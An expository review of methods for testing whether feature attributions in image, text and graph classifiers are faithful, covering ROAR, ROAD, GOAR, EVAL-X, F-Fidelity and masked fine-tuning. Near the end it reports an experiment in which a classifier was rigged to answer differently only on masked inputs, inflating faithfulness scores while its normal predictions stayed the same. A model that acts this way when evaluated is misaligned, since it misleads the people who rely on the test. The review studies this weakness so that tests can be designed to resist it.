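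Unused features can explain why accuracy stays high after removal, but random removal leaves them in the image too. If an attribution scores clearly worse than random, this suggests that removal guided by it leaves extra information in the image.

### The pattern of missing pixels can reveal the class

One source of extra information is the pattern of missing pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution highlights the object. ROAR paints over it with a fixed colour, and the new model learns that paint on the left means "left". Accuracy stays high because of this class leakage, so ROAR gives the correct attribution a bad score. Random removal doesn't cause class leakage, because a random pattern is unrelated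 to the class.

They describe the effect with mutual information, written $I$, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the pattern of removed pixels and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The left side is how much a retrained model could learn about the class from the altered image. The first term on the right, which is the quantity the tester wants, is how much the remaining pixels add for someone who already knows the pattern. The second is how much the pattern reveals by itself, and the third is how much it would still add for someone who has seen the altered image. With a fixed fill colour, anyone can see the pattern in the image, so the third term is zero and the leak in the second term counts in full.

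In the left-or-right example, suppose that both classes are equally common and the background is always the same. The pattern reveals the class completely, which is 1 bit, and the remaining pixels add nothing. With a fixed fill colour, the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and a retrained model can be right every time. If the fill blends perfectly into the background, the pattern can't be recovered from the image, so the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits and the model can only guess. Between these extremes, the amount of information limits accuracy but doesn't determine it exactly. With half a bit, the best possible classifier is right between 75% and 89% of the time.

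The pattern of removed pixels can leak a lot of information about an image's class. Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and it correctly classified 84.5% of intact images. A second network, trained only on the removal patterns from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy. A third network could tell almost perfectly which pixels had the fixed fill colour.

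Rong and colleagues use a less conspicuous fill, which they call noisy linear imputation. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours all have brightness 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel gets 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. Where neighbours are missing too, the averages form a set of linear equations, which a computer solves together. They then add a little random noise to make the averaging harder to detect.

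### ROAD: blended fills without retraining

Rong and colleagues found that this fill let them skip the retraining. Their test, called ROAD for "remove and debias", runs on the task model itself, so the objection about testing the wrong model no longer applies. Evaluating one attribution method on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

Their evidence is that rankings of attribution methods became more consistent. They ranked eight methods by removing either the most relevant features first (MoRF) or the least relevant first (LeRF), each with and without retraining. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

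| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, fixed colour | CIFAR-10, blended | Food-101, fixed colour | Food-101, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, both retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| MoRF and LeRF, neither retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Retrained and not, both MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Retrained and not, both LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The results on both datasets make a good case for skipping retraining, at least for ranking methods. The agreement between removal orders is weaker evidence. On Food-101, ROAD's two orders gave unrelated rankings (−0.03), and the fixed colour gave closer agreement. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' scores on that dataset were often very close, so small differences could change the ranking. They also doubt that perfect agreement is desirable, since one method may be good at finding irrelevant pixels and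 another at finding relevant ones.

The blended images can still be unlike the images the task model was trained on. When Rong and colleagues blended out the 10% of pixels that smoothed integrated gradients scored highest, the task model was right 67.66% of the time and a retrained model 69.72%. When they blended out 90%, the task model was right 24.55% of the time and a retrained model 60.37%. Tests with and without retraining can therefore rank explanations similarly even when unfamiliar inputs have a large effect on accuracy.

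Cai and colleagues raise a different objection. They argue that integrated gradients measure importance relative to a baseline, so a test that fills the gaps with anything else no longer checks what the attribution measured. This is a fair point about what a score means, but filling the gaps with the baseline colour leaves the leak in place.

### Features that count against a class survive removal

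The sign of the scores is a second source of extra information. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so features with negative scores stay until last. Cai and colleagues argue that these features can become clues to the class they used to count against.

Suppose a dataset has 50 images of class A and 50 of class B, and some feature appears in 20 of the A images and 30 of the B images. The task model treats the feature as weak evidence for B, but it also uses other features and classifies every image correctly. The feature gets a positive score in B images, where it supports the prediction, and a negative score in A images, where it counts against the prediction. ROAR therefore deletes it from the 30 B images and leaves it in the 20 A images, so any image that still has the feature must belong to A.

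A classifier that used only this feature would originally have been right 60% of the time, on the 30 B images with the feature and the 30 A images without it. After the alteration, only 20 A images still have the feature. The classifier can now label images with the feature as A and the rest as B, which is right for those 20 A images and all 50 B images, or 70% of the time. The attribution scored the feature correctly, but removing it from the B images made it more useful for telling the classes apart.

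Removal doesn't always have this effect. If the feature had appeared in one A image and 45 B images, it would have given 94% accuracy before removal and 51% afterwards. Cai and colleagues prove that the feature becomes more informative about class A, but their proof uses an approximation and assumes that the feature is more common in the data than class A. The sign problem should be worst when classes share many features, as similar species or handwritten digits do. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, the pixels with negative scores in a handwritten 7 formed a 1.

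An attribution method can also correctly give negative scores to parts of the object itself. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Suppose a feature raises the raw score for "kite" by 1 and the raw score for "parachute" by 2. If the two scores were equal before, the probability of "kite" falls from 0.50 to 0.27, even though its raw score rose. An attribution for the probability should then give the feature a negative score, and ROAR will leave it in the image.

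### Three changes to the removal test

Cai and colleagues' simplest remedy, written |ROAR|, is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores. Hooker and colleagues had in effect tried this when they squared the scores of their basic methods, which moved those methods from below random to slightly above it. Squaring adds no information about the model, so the sign problem probably explains much of why the original scores did worse than random. Ignoring the sign does change what the ranking represents, from which features supported the prediction to which ones influenced it in either direction.

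The second remedy is KAR (keep and retrain), which Cai and colleagues call KEAR. It tests whether the highlighted features are useful, without requiring the rest to be useless. On CIFAR-10, models trained on a random tenth of the pixels reached 63.34% accuracy, compared with 72.58% for the top tenth by plain gradients, 83.45% by SmoothGrad and 83.86% by integrated gradients.

Class leakage can make KEAR scores misleadingly high. Rong and colleagues give the example of an attribution that removes pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. The attribution explains nothing, but a retrained model could identify the class from the pattern of removed pixels, and the attribution would get a perfect score.

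Comparing the top and bottom of a ranking helps expose such cases. Cai and colleagues suggest that an effective method should do better when its top features are kept than when they are removed. SmoothGrad fails this check on CIFAR-10, where models trained on its bottom tenth of pixels reached 84.16% accuracy, slightly more than the 83.45% for its top tenth. Integrated gradients passes, with 79.54% for the bottom tenth and 83.86% for the top.

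The third remedy is the hundredfold faster version that fine-tunes only the network's final layer. Before fine-tuning, the tester either keeps only the top-scoring features (KAFT-C) or removes the features with the largest absolute scores (|RAFT-C|). The earlier layers can't learn to use features they previously ignored. But the final layer still trains on images altered by the attribution under test, so it may learn something from the pattern of missing pixels.

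Cai and colleagues ran both tests on ImageNet with ResNet-50 and SwinT, a vision transformer. Before any pixels were removed, ResNet-50 classified 76.13% of images correctly and SwinT 81.47%. The table gives accuracy after removing 40% of the pixels. Higher is better in the "keep" columns (KAFT-C), and lower is better in the "remove" columns (|RAFT-C|).

| Ranking | ResNet-50, keep | ResNet-50, remove | SwinT, keep | SwinT, remove |
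|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.27% | 43.27% | 51.62% | 51.62% |
| Plain gradient | 36.37% | 32.74% | 49.65% | 54.43% |
| SmoothGrad | 33.99% | 22.64% | 43.77% | 29.82% |
| Gradient times input | 46.20% | 29.21% | 55.90% | 53.51% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.89% | 25.72% | 57.39% | 54.91% |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 57.55% | 22.26% | 69.33% | 38.52% |

Even with the changes, plain gradients and SmoothGrad do worse than random in both "keep" columns. On ResNet-50, integrated gradients do clearly better than random in both tests. On SwinT, they do somewhat better than random when the tester keeps their top pixels and slightly worse when the tester removes them.

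Cai and colleagues suggest two causes for the failure on SwinT. If the model's output is nearly flat along most of the straight path from the baseline to the image, the summed gradients contain little useful information. Gradient times input takes a gradient at only one point and gives similar results, which fits this explanation.

The other possible cause is cancellation. For the function $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the two values are equal all along the straight path between these points, so the output stays at zero and both features score zero. Yet changing either feature alone would change the output. Adding noise moves the calculation off the straight line, which may be why the smoothed version does much better. Cai and colleagues offer these as possible explanations and did not test them separately.

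### Judging a test by what theory predicts

Cai and colleagues expect integrated gradients to beat SmoothGrad, and SmoothGrad to beat plain gradients, because of how the methods work. They treat ROAR's disagreement with this order as a flaw and the KEAR family's agreement as a strength. This reasoning is partly circular, because a test chosen for ranking integrated gradients first can't then serve as evidence that they deserve to be first. When KAFT-C also contradicted the theory in the SwinT result, Cai and colleagues blamed the attribution method, although they had blamed the test when ROAR did so.

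Their case does not depend entirely on this reasoning, though. The example with classes A and B shows that negative scores can distort ROAR, whatever one believes about integrated gradients. KAFT-C can also evidently return results its designers did not expect.

Other tests give little support to the assumption that methods with stronger theoretical foundations score better. Gevaert and colleagues compared methods on eight datasets and found that DeepSHAP, which has a strong basis in game theory, did not always beat a related method that needs less computation. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) found that DeepSHAP and integrated gradients both did poorly on ImageNet in two kinds of test without retraining. One removed or inserted pixels in order of importance. The other masked random sets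 of pixels and checked whether the change in output matched the sum of those pixels' scores. Both tests used masks on an unadapted model, so they have the off-distribution problem. But they avoid ROAR's problems with retraining, so those problems alone don't explain the low scores of integrated gradients.

### Smooth maps score better

Song, Cha and Seo (2026) show in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that the shape of the removed region matters even when it is chosen at random. Using CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, they compared deleting scattered random pixels with deleting one random rectangle of the same total area. Lower accuracy counts as a better score.

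| Share of image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.56% | 72.69% | 70.99% | 67.72% | 61.95% |
| Random rectangle | 65.86% | 43.84% | 28.15% | 17.05% | 5.33% |

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a model can infer much of a missing pixel from those around it. Removing a rectangle removes those neighbours too. A method can therefore beat the random baseline, which removes scattered pixels, simply by removing compact regions. This weakens the defence that Hooker and colleagues base on that baseline.

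Song and colleagues then asked whether blurring an attribution improves its score. Their argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing a signal can't add information about its source. Let $Z$ stand for the model and the attribution method, $X$ for the image, $A$ for the attribution and $\tilde{A}$ for the same attribution after a blur that uses nothing except $A$. Then

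$$I(Z;\tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z;A \mid X)$$

Blurring the attribution for a given image adds no information about the model, so any improvement in the ROAR score must have another cause.

They also construct an extreme case. Each input has two features, each set by a separate fair coin flip, and the label equals the first. The attribution ranks the first feature higher half the time and the second higher the other half. After removal of the higher-ranked feature, the best possible classifier is right 75% of the time. Replacing every attribution with a constant one that ranks the first feature higher discards all information about which feature the original attribution picked. But removal now always deletes the label's only source, so accuracy falls to 50% and the ROAR score improves.

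In the main experiments, Song and colleagues applied two kinds of smoothing to nine maps, including some baselines, on three image datasets at three removal levels. That made 81 comparisons for each kind. ROAR scores improved in 74 comparisons with one kind and 76 with the other. ROAD scores improved in 76 and 78, so ROAD's blended fill does not solve this problem. Many of the differences were small. Grad-CAM showed no clear pattern, probably because its maps are already coarse.

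They also measured the smoothness of unprocessed maps by their total variation, which is low when neighbouring pixels tend to have similar scores. In a straight-line fit for each dataset and removal level, total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in ROAR accuracy between methods.

Zhang and colleagues had noticed the same effect when they tested InputIBA, a method that searches for the pixels containing the information used by a network's deeper layers. On CIFAR-10, it scored slightly worse under ROAR than Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations, which both produce smooth maps. The gap disappeared when Zhang and colleagues smoothed InputIBA's maps.

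The improvement from blurring may sometimes be deserved. If pixel scores are noisy and neighbouring pixels matter about equally, a blurred map could rank pixels more accurately, just as the average of several noisy measurements is usually closer to the truth than a single one. Both blurring and averaging discard information, but the inequality limits only how much information an attribution contains, not how well the order of its scores reflects the model. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of bias, because they contained no signal for the smoothing to recover.

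Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation beside every ROAR or ROAD score. Researchers could also compare each method with random maps of similar smoothness, so that it could not outscore them through compactness alone.

### Moving the whole image instead of deleting pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, question deleting pixels at all. Suppose two images from different classes differ only in that one is slightly brighter at each of 100 pixels. ROAR has to delete all 100 pixels before the images become indistinguishable. If the same images were described by their overall brightness and 99 other numbers, deleting a single number would be enough, so the result depends on the coordinates used to describe the image.

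They also object that the test either deletes a pixel entirely or keeps it. If two images differ by 1 in the first pixel and by 2 in the second, a correct attribution ranks the second pixel higher. An attribution with the reverse order gets the same ROAR score, because either pixel alone is enough to tell the images apart, so accuracy falls only when both are deleted.

GOAR treats an attribution as a direction in which to move the whole image.

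1. Subtract the attribution from the image, multiplied by a chosen strength.
2. Add a little noise, then use a diffusion model, which is a generative model trained to remove noise from images, to bring the result back towards realistic pictures.
3. Retrain on the altered images.
4. Repeat at greater strengths and count every image that the retrained models have misclassified at least once.

The count is cumulative because an image pushed too far can become recognisable again.

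Park and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 64 features, where they knew the direction that separates the two classes. They mixed that direction with increasing amounts of noise. GOAR scores worsened as the noise grew, while ROAR and ROAD gave the same result at every noise level.

Another test used OpenXAI, a benchmark that compares attributions with the known workings of simple models such as logistic regression. On two tables of personal and credit data, GOAR scores had correlations of 0.97 and 0.95 with how well each attribution method identified the right top features, while ROAR scores had correlations of −0.75 and −0.63. GOAR scores were less closely related to whether a method got the signs of the attributions right, with a correlation of 0.15 on one table.

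However, this comparison favours gradients. In logistic regression, the gradient is always a multiple of the model's coefficients, so plain gradients necessarily agree with the reference answer. GOAR seems to favour gradients too, since the gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input changes the output fastest. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best across Park and colleagues' datasets, whereas Cai and colleagues' tests mostly favoured integrated gradients. An integrated-gradients score measures a contribution to the output, and it is not obvious that subtracting it from a pixel's brightness tests it fairly.

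The diffusion step is essential. Without it, every attribution method did worse than random because the retrained models learned to recognise artificial patterns left by the subtraction, which is another form of class leakage. The step took three to four minutes for all of CIFAR-10 on one graphics card. Park and colleagues warn that it may miss broad, gradual patterns, and Cai and colleagues note that a generative model gives the tester less control over what has changed. GOAR also retrains, so the objection that retraining tests the wrong model still applies.

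Park and colleagues concede that deleting pixels is acceptable if the aim is to rank individual pixels. Most users of attributions want to know which words or pixels mattered, so the argument about coordinates has limited relevance to them. The all-or-nothing problem remains, because it concerns whether the test can distinguish a good ranking from a worse one.

### Which of the original findings hold up

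Hooker and colleagues found that new models can classify images well with 90% of the pixels randomly removed. This finding is secure because it does not depend on any attribution method. Their point that a tester needs a random baseline is also secure, but a method that removes compact regions can too easily beat a baseline that removes scattered random pixels.

Cai and colleagues also reproduced the basic methods' poor scores on three datasets, and Park and colleagues found that every method they tested scored below random on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, under both ROAR and ROAD. But these scores don't establish that the attributions are less faithful than random ones, because class leakage and the sign problem can each produce below-random scores. For integrated gradients, the evidence now varies with the model and the test.

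The claim that SmoothGrad does not improve on a single estimate does not always hold. Rong and colleagues ranked four versions of integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 by removing the most relevant pixels first and retraining models on the resulting images. The SmoothGrad version ranked last when the removed pixels were replaced with a fixed colour, but first when they were replaced with the blended fill.

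The same change put SmoothGrad-Squared third and VarGrad fourth, although Hooker and colleagues had found these two methods far ahead of the rest. Both avoid the sign problem because they ignore the sign of the gradients, and they benefit from compactness because they tend to remove whole objects. They may also have a real advantage, since smoothing other methods' maps usually produced gains much smaller than the 50-point lead over random that these two had on ImageNet. Measuring that advantage would require comparing them with random maps that remove equally compact regions, which neither Hooker and colleagues nor Song and colleagues did.

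## Can a model be trained once so that masked inputs are familiar to it?

ROAR (remove and retrain) needs new models for every attribution method, and those models can learn from the pattern of removed features. Both problems arise because the attributions determine the training masks. Training one model with randomly masked features avoids both, because testers can use that model for every attribution and random masks contain no information about the label. Testers can also check the explanation of a single prediction, because the model gives an output for each altered input.

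Researchers have trained three kinds of model on masked inputs: an evaluation model built from scratch, a fine-tuned copy of the task model, and the task model itself.

### A separate evaluator: EVAL-X

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines classifiers in which a selector picks input features and a predictor classifies the input from those features alone. Because the two train together, the selector can learn to encode the class in the positions it picks. One such system, L2X, correctly classified 96.0% of handwritten digits even though its predictor received only one pixel of each image. ROAR would not detect this encoding, because a model retrained on the same selections can learn the same code.

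To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues built an evaluator called EVAL-X. During its training, they mask each feature with probability one half, independently of the others. Let $x$ be an input with label $y$, $r$ a random pattern of kept features and $m(x,r)$ the masked input. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q(y \mid m(x,r))\big]$$

where $q$ is the probability that the evaluator gives to the correct label. A perfect evaluator would output the true probability of each class given whichever features are visible. The tester shows it only the features that an explanation selected and measures its accuracy.

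Given the single pixels L2X selected, EVAL-X identified the digit correctly 11.4% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy for two other jointly trained systems fell from about 93% to 50.3% and 56.9%. For REAL-X, a system by Jethani and colleagues whose predictor also trains on random masks, it fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

The fixed masking rate is a weakness. These images have 784 pixels, so a training example keeps 392 on average and almost always between 350 and 434. An image with one visible pixel is therefore far outside what EVAL-X saw in training. The verdict on L2X still holds, since one pixel can hardly identify a digit, but the 11.4% score could partly reflect how unfamiliar the input is.

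EVAL-X also tests whether the selected features are evidence for the correct label, which is different from whether a given model used them. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed the difference with film reviews in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They took the label a model had predicted and highlighted the words in the review most typical of that label in the training data, using no other information about the model. EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time with ten highlighted tokens and 92.4% with 100, compared with 92.5% for the original model on whole reviews.

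Hsia and colleagues conclude that EVAL-X fails to detect explanations that merely encode the prediction. A milder reading is that words typical of negative reviews are evidence of a negative review, so EVAL-X scored them correctly. On that reading, the mistake would be treating its score as a measure of faithfulness. In Jethani and colleagues' framework, the evaluator can also learn a model's outputs instead of the true labels. That would bring it closer to the task model, but it could still match the model's outputs while relying on different features.

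### A fine-tuned copy: F-Fidelity

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, start from the task model. They copy it and fine-tune the copy on inputs from which they have randomly removed up to a tenth of the features. They then apply the same limit during the test. Let $n$ be the number of features, $s$ the number highlighted, $\alpha$ the share of highlighted features to remove (normally 0.5) and $\beta$ the limit (normally 0.1). Each trial removes

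$$\min(\alpha s,\ \beta n)$$

features, chosen at random from the highlighted ones. Zheng and colleagues average 50 trials per input. The score is accuracy before removal minus accuracy afterwards, so higher is better. A companion score removes features that were not highlighted, and there a smaller fall is better.

In an image of 1,000 pixels with 100 highlighted, each trial removes 50. With 400 highlighted, half would be 200, but the limit reduces this to 100. The copy therefore never has to classify a mostly empty image. But the test can't show what happens when all the highlighted features disappear together. It may also miss redundant evidence, because removing a random half of the redundant features leaves the other half in place.

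Fine-tuning made image models much more robust to missing pixels. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, removing a random 10% of pixels reduced a ResNet's accuracy from 73.23% to 41.81%. The fine-tuned copy scored 73.10% on intact images and 72.97% on images with 10% of pixels removed.

To check whether F-Fidelity ranks attributions correctly, Zheng and colleagues created attributions whose order of quality they knew. They added noise to attributions from established methods, making six versions of each with noise levels of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. More noise should make an attribution worse, so a good test should rank the versions from least to most noisy. They repeated the test for 19 highlight sizes, from 5% to 95% of the features.

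The table gives the average rank correlation with the correct order when the test removes highlighted features. Signs are set so that 1 means the correct order and −1 means the reverse. The image models are ResNets and the text model is an LSTM.

| Data and starting attribution | Plain masking | ROAR | Random removal, no fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
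| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.57 | −0.76 | −0.09 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-100, LayerCAM | −0.53 | −0.81 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.42 | −0.54 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 film reviews, integrated gradients | 1.00 | not tested | 1.00 | 0.99 |

On CIFAR-100, plain masking and ROAR tended to rank the noisier Grad-CAM maps above the cleaner ones, while F-Fidelity ranked them mostly correctly. R-Fidelity, an earlier method that removes a random part of the highlight without fine-tuning the model, did as well as F-Fidelity in four of the six rows. Fine-tuning mattered for the Grad-CAM and LayerCAM maps on CIFAR-100.

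Plain masking was already accurate on text, where the LSTM lost less than three points of accuracy when a tenth of the tokens were missing. Zheng and colleagues recommend simpler tests for models this robust, and suggest first measuring accuracy under random masking to decide whether fine-tuning is worthwhile.

These experiments assume that the starting attribution is better than noise. If it isn't, there is no correct order to recover. Detecting added noise is also probably easier than choosing between two reasonable methods that disagree, where the correct order is unknown.

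The limit on removals can also reveal how many features matter. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 pixels matter equally and the attribution ranks them first. The number removed grows until 200 pixels are highlighted, when it reaches the limit of 100. The score then stays level until 250 pixels are highlighted and falls after that, because some of the 100 removed pixels are now irrelevant. Zheng and colleagues prove a general version of this result under idealised assumptions. On digit images where they controlled the share of the picture that the digit filled, the scores changed direction near the true share, though gradually.

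Comparing two attribution methods on Tiny ImageNet took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 with ROAR. Fine-tuning took 2,925 of F-Fidelity's 4,026 seconds and is needed only once. Each further method would add about 550 seconds with F-Fidelity and about 3,700 with ROAR.

The copy can still differ from the task model. Zheng and colleagues found that the more features they masked during fine-tuning, the less the copy's predictions agreed with the original's, which is one reason for the 10% limit. Grad-CAM maps for the two models looked similar on example images, but that comparison relies on an attribution method to show that the models work alike.

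### Training the task model itself

Hase and colleagues object that scores from a separate evaluator may not reflect faithfulness to the task model. Their solution, Counterfactual Training, trains the task model itself on both whole and masked texts. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens.

Across six text datasets, Counterfactual Training lowered accuracy on whole texts by an average of 0.7 points and raised accuracy on randomly masked texts by up to 22.9 points. When Hase and colleagues removed tokens from an ordinary BERT model's input on SST-2, replacing them with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing them with [MASK]. The differences between replacements almost disappeared in models with Counterfactual Training, though Hase and colleagues tested those models on another dataset.

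Comprehensiveness scores were often much lower for the newly trained models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, LIME's score fell from 52.02 to 36.25 points. The score for random search, which tries many random highlights and keeps the one whose removal lowers confidence most, fell from 55.78 to 31.62. Hase and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the earlier scores, because a highlight that sends confidence to an extreme is easier to find when training has not shaped the model's response to those inputs.

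The new training may also have changed what the models rely on. If a model is often trained on "The movie is great. I really liked it." with "great" hidden, it may learn to use "liked" as well, so removing "great" will lower its confidence less. Both comprehensiveness scores would then be correct, and they would differ because the models work differently. The experiments don't distinguish this explanation from the first.

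In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) extend the training to every level of masking. They leave half of each batch intact. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of its tokens at random. They use both an intact and a masked copy of the validation data to decide when to stop training. They call the result a faithfulness measurable model.

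They applied this to RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets and found no loss of performance on whole texts. Training took roughly twice as many passes through the data and was sometimes unstable for the larger version of RoBERTa on two sets of artificial puzzles. Masking every training text instead of half of them reduced performance.

A simple check is to mask the entire text, leaving only its length. A model should then do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than this baseline, but models with masked fine-tuning reached it.

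The faithfulness test then works like Recursive ROAR but without retraining, so the same trained model produces the prediction, the attribution and the test result.

### Random masks and chosen masks

Masks based on an attribution are not random, and they may be very rare among the random masks used in training. Suppose a review has 20 words, four of which express an opinion. With a good attribution, the test masks those four and leaves the other 16 visible. If the masking rate in training varies evenly between 0% and 100%, that exact pattern appears about once in 100,000 masked versions of the review. All four opinion words are hidden in about a fifth of the versions, but in those an average of 13 of the other 16 words are hidden too. Training therefore includes many versions with the opinion words missing, but very few in which the rest of the review is intact.

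Madsen and colleagues therefore test whether masks based on an attribution produce unusual activity inside the model. They use MaSF, a method other researchers developed for image models.

1. Mask the validation texts at random, as in training, and record the distribution of each of the model's internal values.
2. Mask a test text according to the attribution, and calculate a p-value for each internal value, which is low if the value would be unusual under random masking.
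3. Combine these into one p-value for the text, and then combine the texts' p-values into one for the whole test set.

The last step uses Simes's method. If $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(k)}$ are the sorted p-values of $k$ texts, the combined value is

$$p = \min_i \frac{k\,p_{(i)}}{i}$$

For four texts with p-values of 0.01, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.80, the candidates are 0.04, 0.60, 0.67 and 0.80, so the result is 0.04. A result below 0.05 counts as evidence that some of the texts are off-distribution.

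Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. They failed on a few datasets when every token was masked, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to the small number of almost fully masked texts in the validation data.

As Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, passing the test does not prove that the inputs are on-distribution, because the test assumes that they are and can only find evidence against this. It could miss an unusual combination of internal values that are each ordinary. It also does not measure whether the model's output is sensible, so the researchers use it alongside ordinary performance measures. It is still a more direct check than Hase and colleagues made. Their robustness results came from random masks, and they say they cannot guarantee that their training removes the influence of the random seed.

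### An advantage for methods that use masking

Masked fine-tuning also affects the attributions. Leave-one-out computes attributions by masking, so it works better when the model handles masks sensibly. Beam search searches for the masking order that scores best on the faithfulness test itself.

The table shows the relative area between curves (RACU), where 0% means no better than random masking. Signed methods distinguish tokens that support the prediction from those that count against it, while absolute methods ignore this distinction. Recursive ROAR scores are available for only some methods.

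| Attribution method | SST-2 | SST-2, Recursive ROAR | bAbI-2 | bAbI-2, Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 40.4% | 26.1% | 96.3% | 57.8% |
| Gradient times input, absolute | 23.5% | 18.6% | 92.0% | 48.1% |
| Gradient times input, signed | −12.2% | – | 65.7% | – |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 45.3% | 32.9% | 98.3% | 42.0% |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6% | – | 136.3% | – |
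| Leave-one-out, absolute | 54.9% | – | 96.3% | – |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3% | – | 136.0% | – |
| Beam search | 187.3% | – | 139.2% | – |

A signed method can score above 100% because it can push the model toward the wrong answer as well as remove evidence. If it masks the positive words in a mixed review and leaves the negative ones, the model may switch its prediction to "negative". Accuracy then falls below its level for fully masked text, which the formula uses as the minimum. Madsen and colleagues leave readers to decide whether comparing signed and absolute methods is fair.

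Beam search searches for a high score on this test, so its 187.3% is not independent evidence of faithfulness. Leave-one-out has a similar but smaller advantage, because it measures the effect of masking single tokens and the test measures the effect of masking groups. This advantage is legitimate for someone who wants to know how masking affects the model, but the scores are weaker support for the broader claim that these methods describe the model's reasoning better than gradients do.

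Madsen and colleagues also argue that masked fine-tuning makes attributions more faithful. They did not compare faithfulness scores with and without masked fine-tuning, because they consider the test invalid for models without it. Scores were higher than under Recursive ROAR, which suggests they may be right, but the two sets of scores come from different models and different tests, and class leakage can lower scores under Recursive ROAR.

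### Fine-tuning for graphs

*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) adapted retraining to graph neural networks, which classify objects such as molecules from their nodes (atoms) and the edges that connect them (bonds). It removes the highest-scoring 10% of edges from every graph, fine-tunes the trained model on the resulting graphs, measures its error rate, and repeats this for larger shares up to 90%. Because it fine-tunes again for every attribution method and removal level, it is vulnerable to class leakage, as ROAR is, and needs more computation than training once.

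Amara and colleagues' controls show why some adaptation is needed. In one artificial dataset, each graph contains a group of edges shaped like either a house or a grid, and the shape determines the label. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell even when they removed the irrelevant edges first. With fine-tuning, accuracy held steady when they did this, but fell sharply when they removed the edges of the house or grid.

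A second score, EdgeRank, checks whether the most informative edges come first. If $G(t)$ is the error rate after removing a share $t$ of the edges, then

$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\dots,\,0.8} (1-t)\,\big[G(t+0.1)-G(t)\big]$$

A 0.3 rise in the error rate after the first removal adds 0.3 to the score, but the same rise after the last removal adds only 0.06.

Several methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, did no better than random. But removing random edges also did about as much damage as removing the known correct edges on all but one of the datasets with known answers. Amara and colleagues explain that informative edges are strongly related, so losing a few of them by chance can spoil the whole pattern. So on these datasets, failing to beat random is weak evidence against a method. Amara and colleagues recommend GInX-Eval for occasional validation, not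 routine use, because of the computation it requires.

### The measured model and the deployed one

Madsen and colleagues' approach gives direct evidence about a deployed model only if that model was fine-tuned on masked inputs. A bank that already uses an ordinary classifier would have to replace it with a fine-tuned version. Keeping the original and testing a fine-tuned classifier with similar accuracy would not be enough, because two models can agree on every real input and still respond differently to masked ones.

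In an extreme example, Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to recognise whether a film review was intact, reduced to its highlighted words, or missing them. They used it to change a model's outputs only for the altered reviews. The model's predictions on intact test reviews stayed the same, but the comprehensiveness of its attention scores rose from 0.18 to 0.89, and that of random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65. Training on masked reviews with their correct labels would work against this deliberate manipulation, but the developer also controls that training and can influence the score through it.

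Replacing a model with one trained on masked inputs is harder for the language models behind most chatbots, which predict text one token at a time and have no built-in mask token. Madsen and colleagues suggested adding one during training but did not test this. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* instead trains a model, Steerling-8B, from the start to restore text with anywhere from 0% to 100% of its tokens masked, so missing tokens are a normal part of its input. Its average benchmark results were within about 10% of those of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

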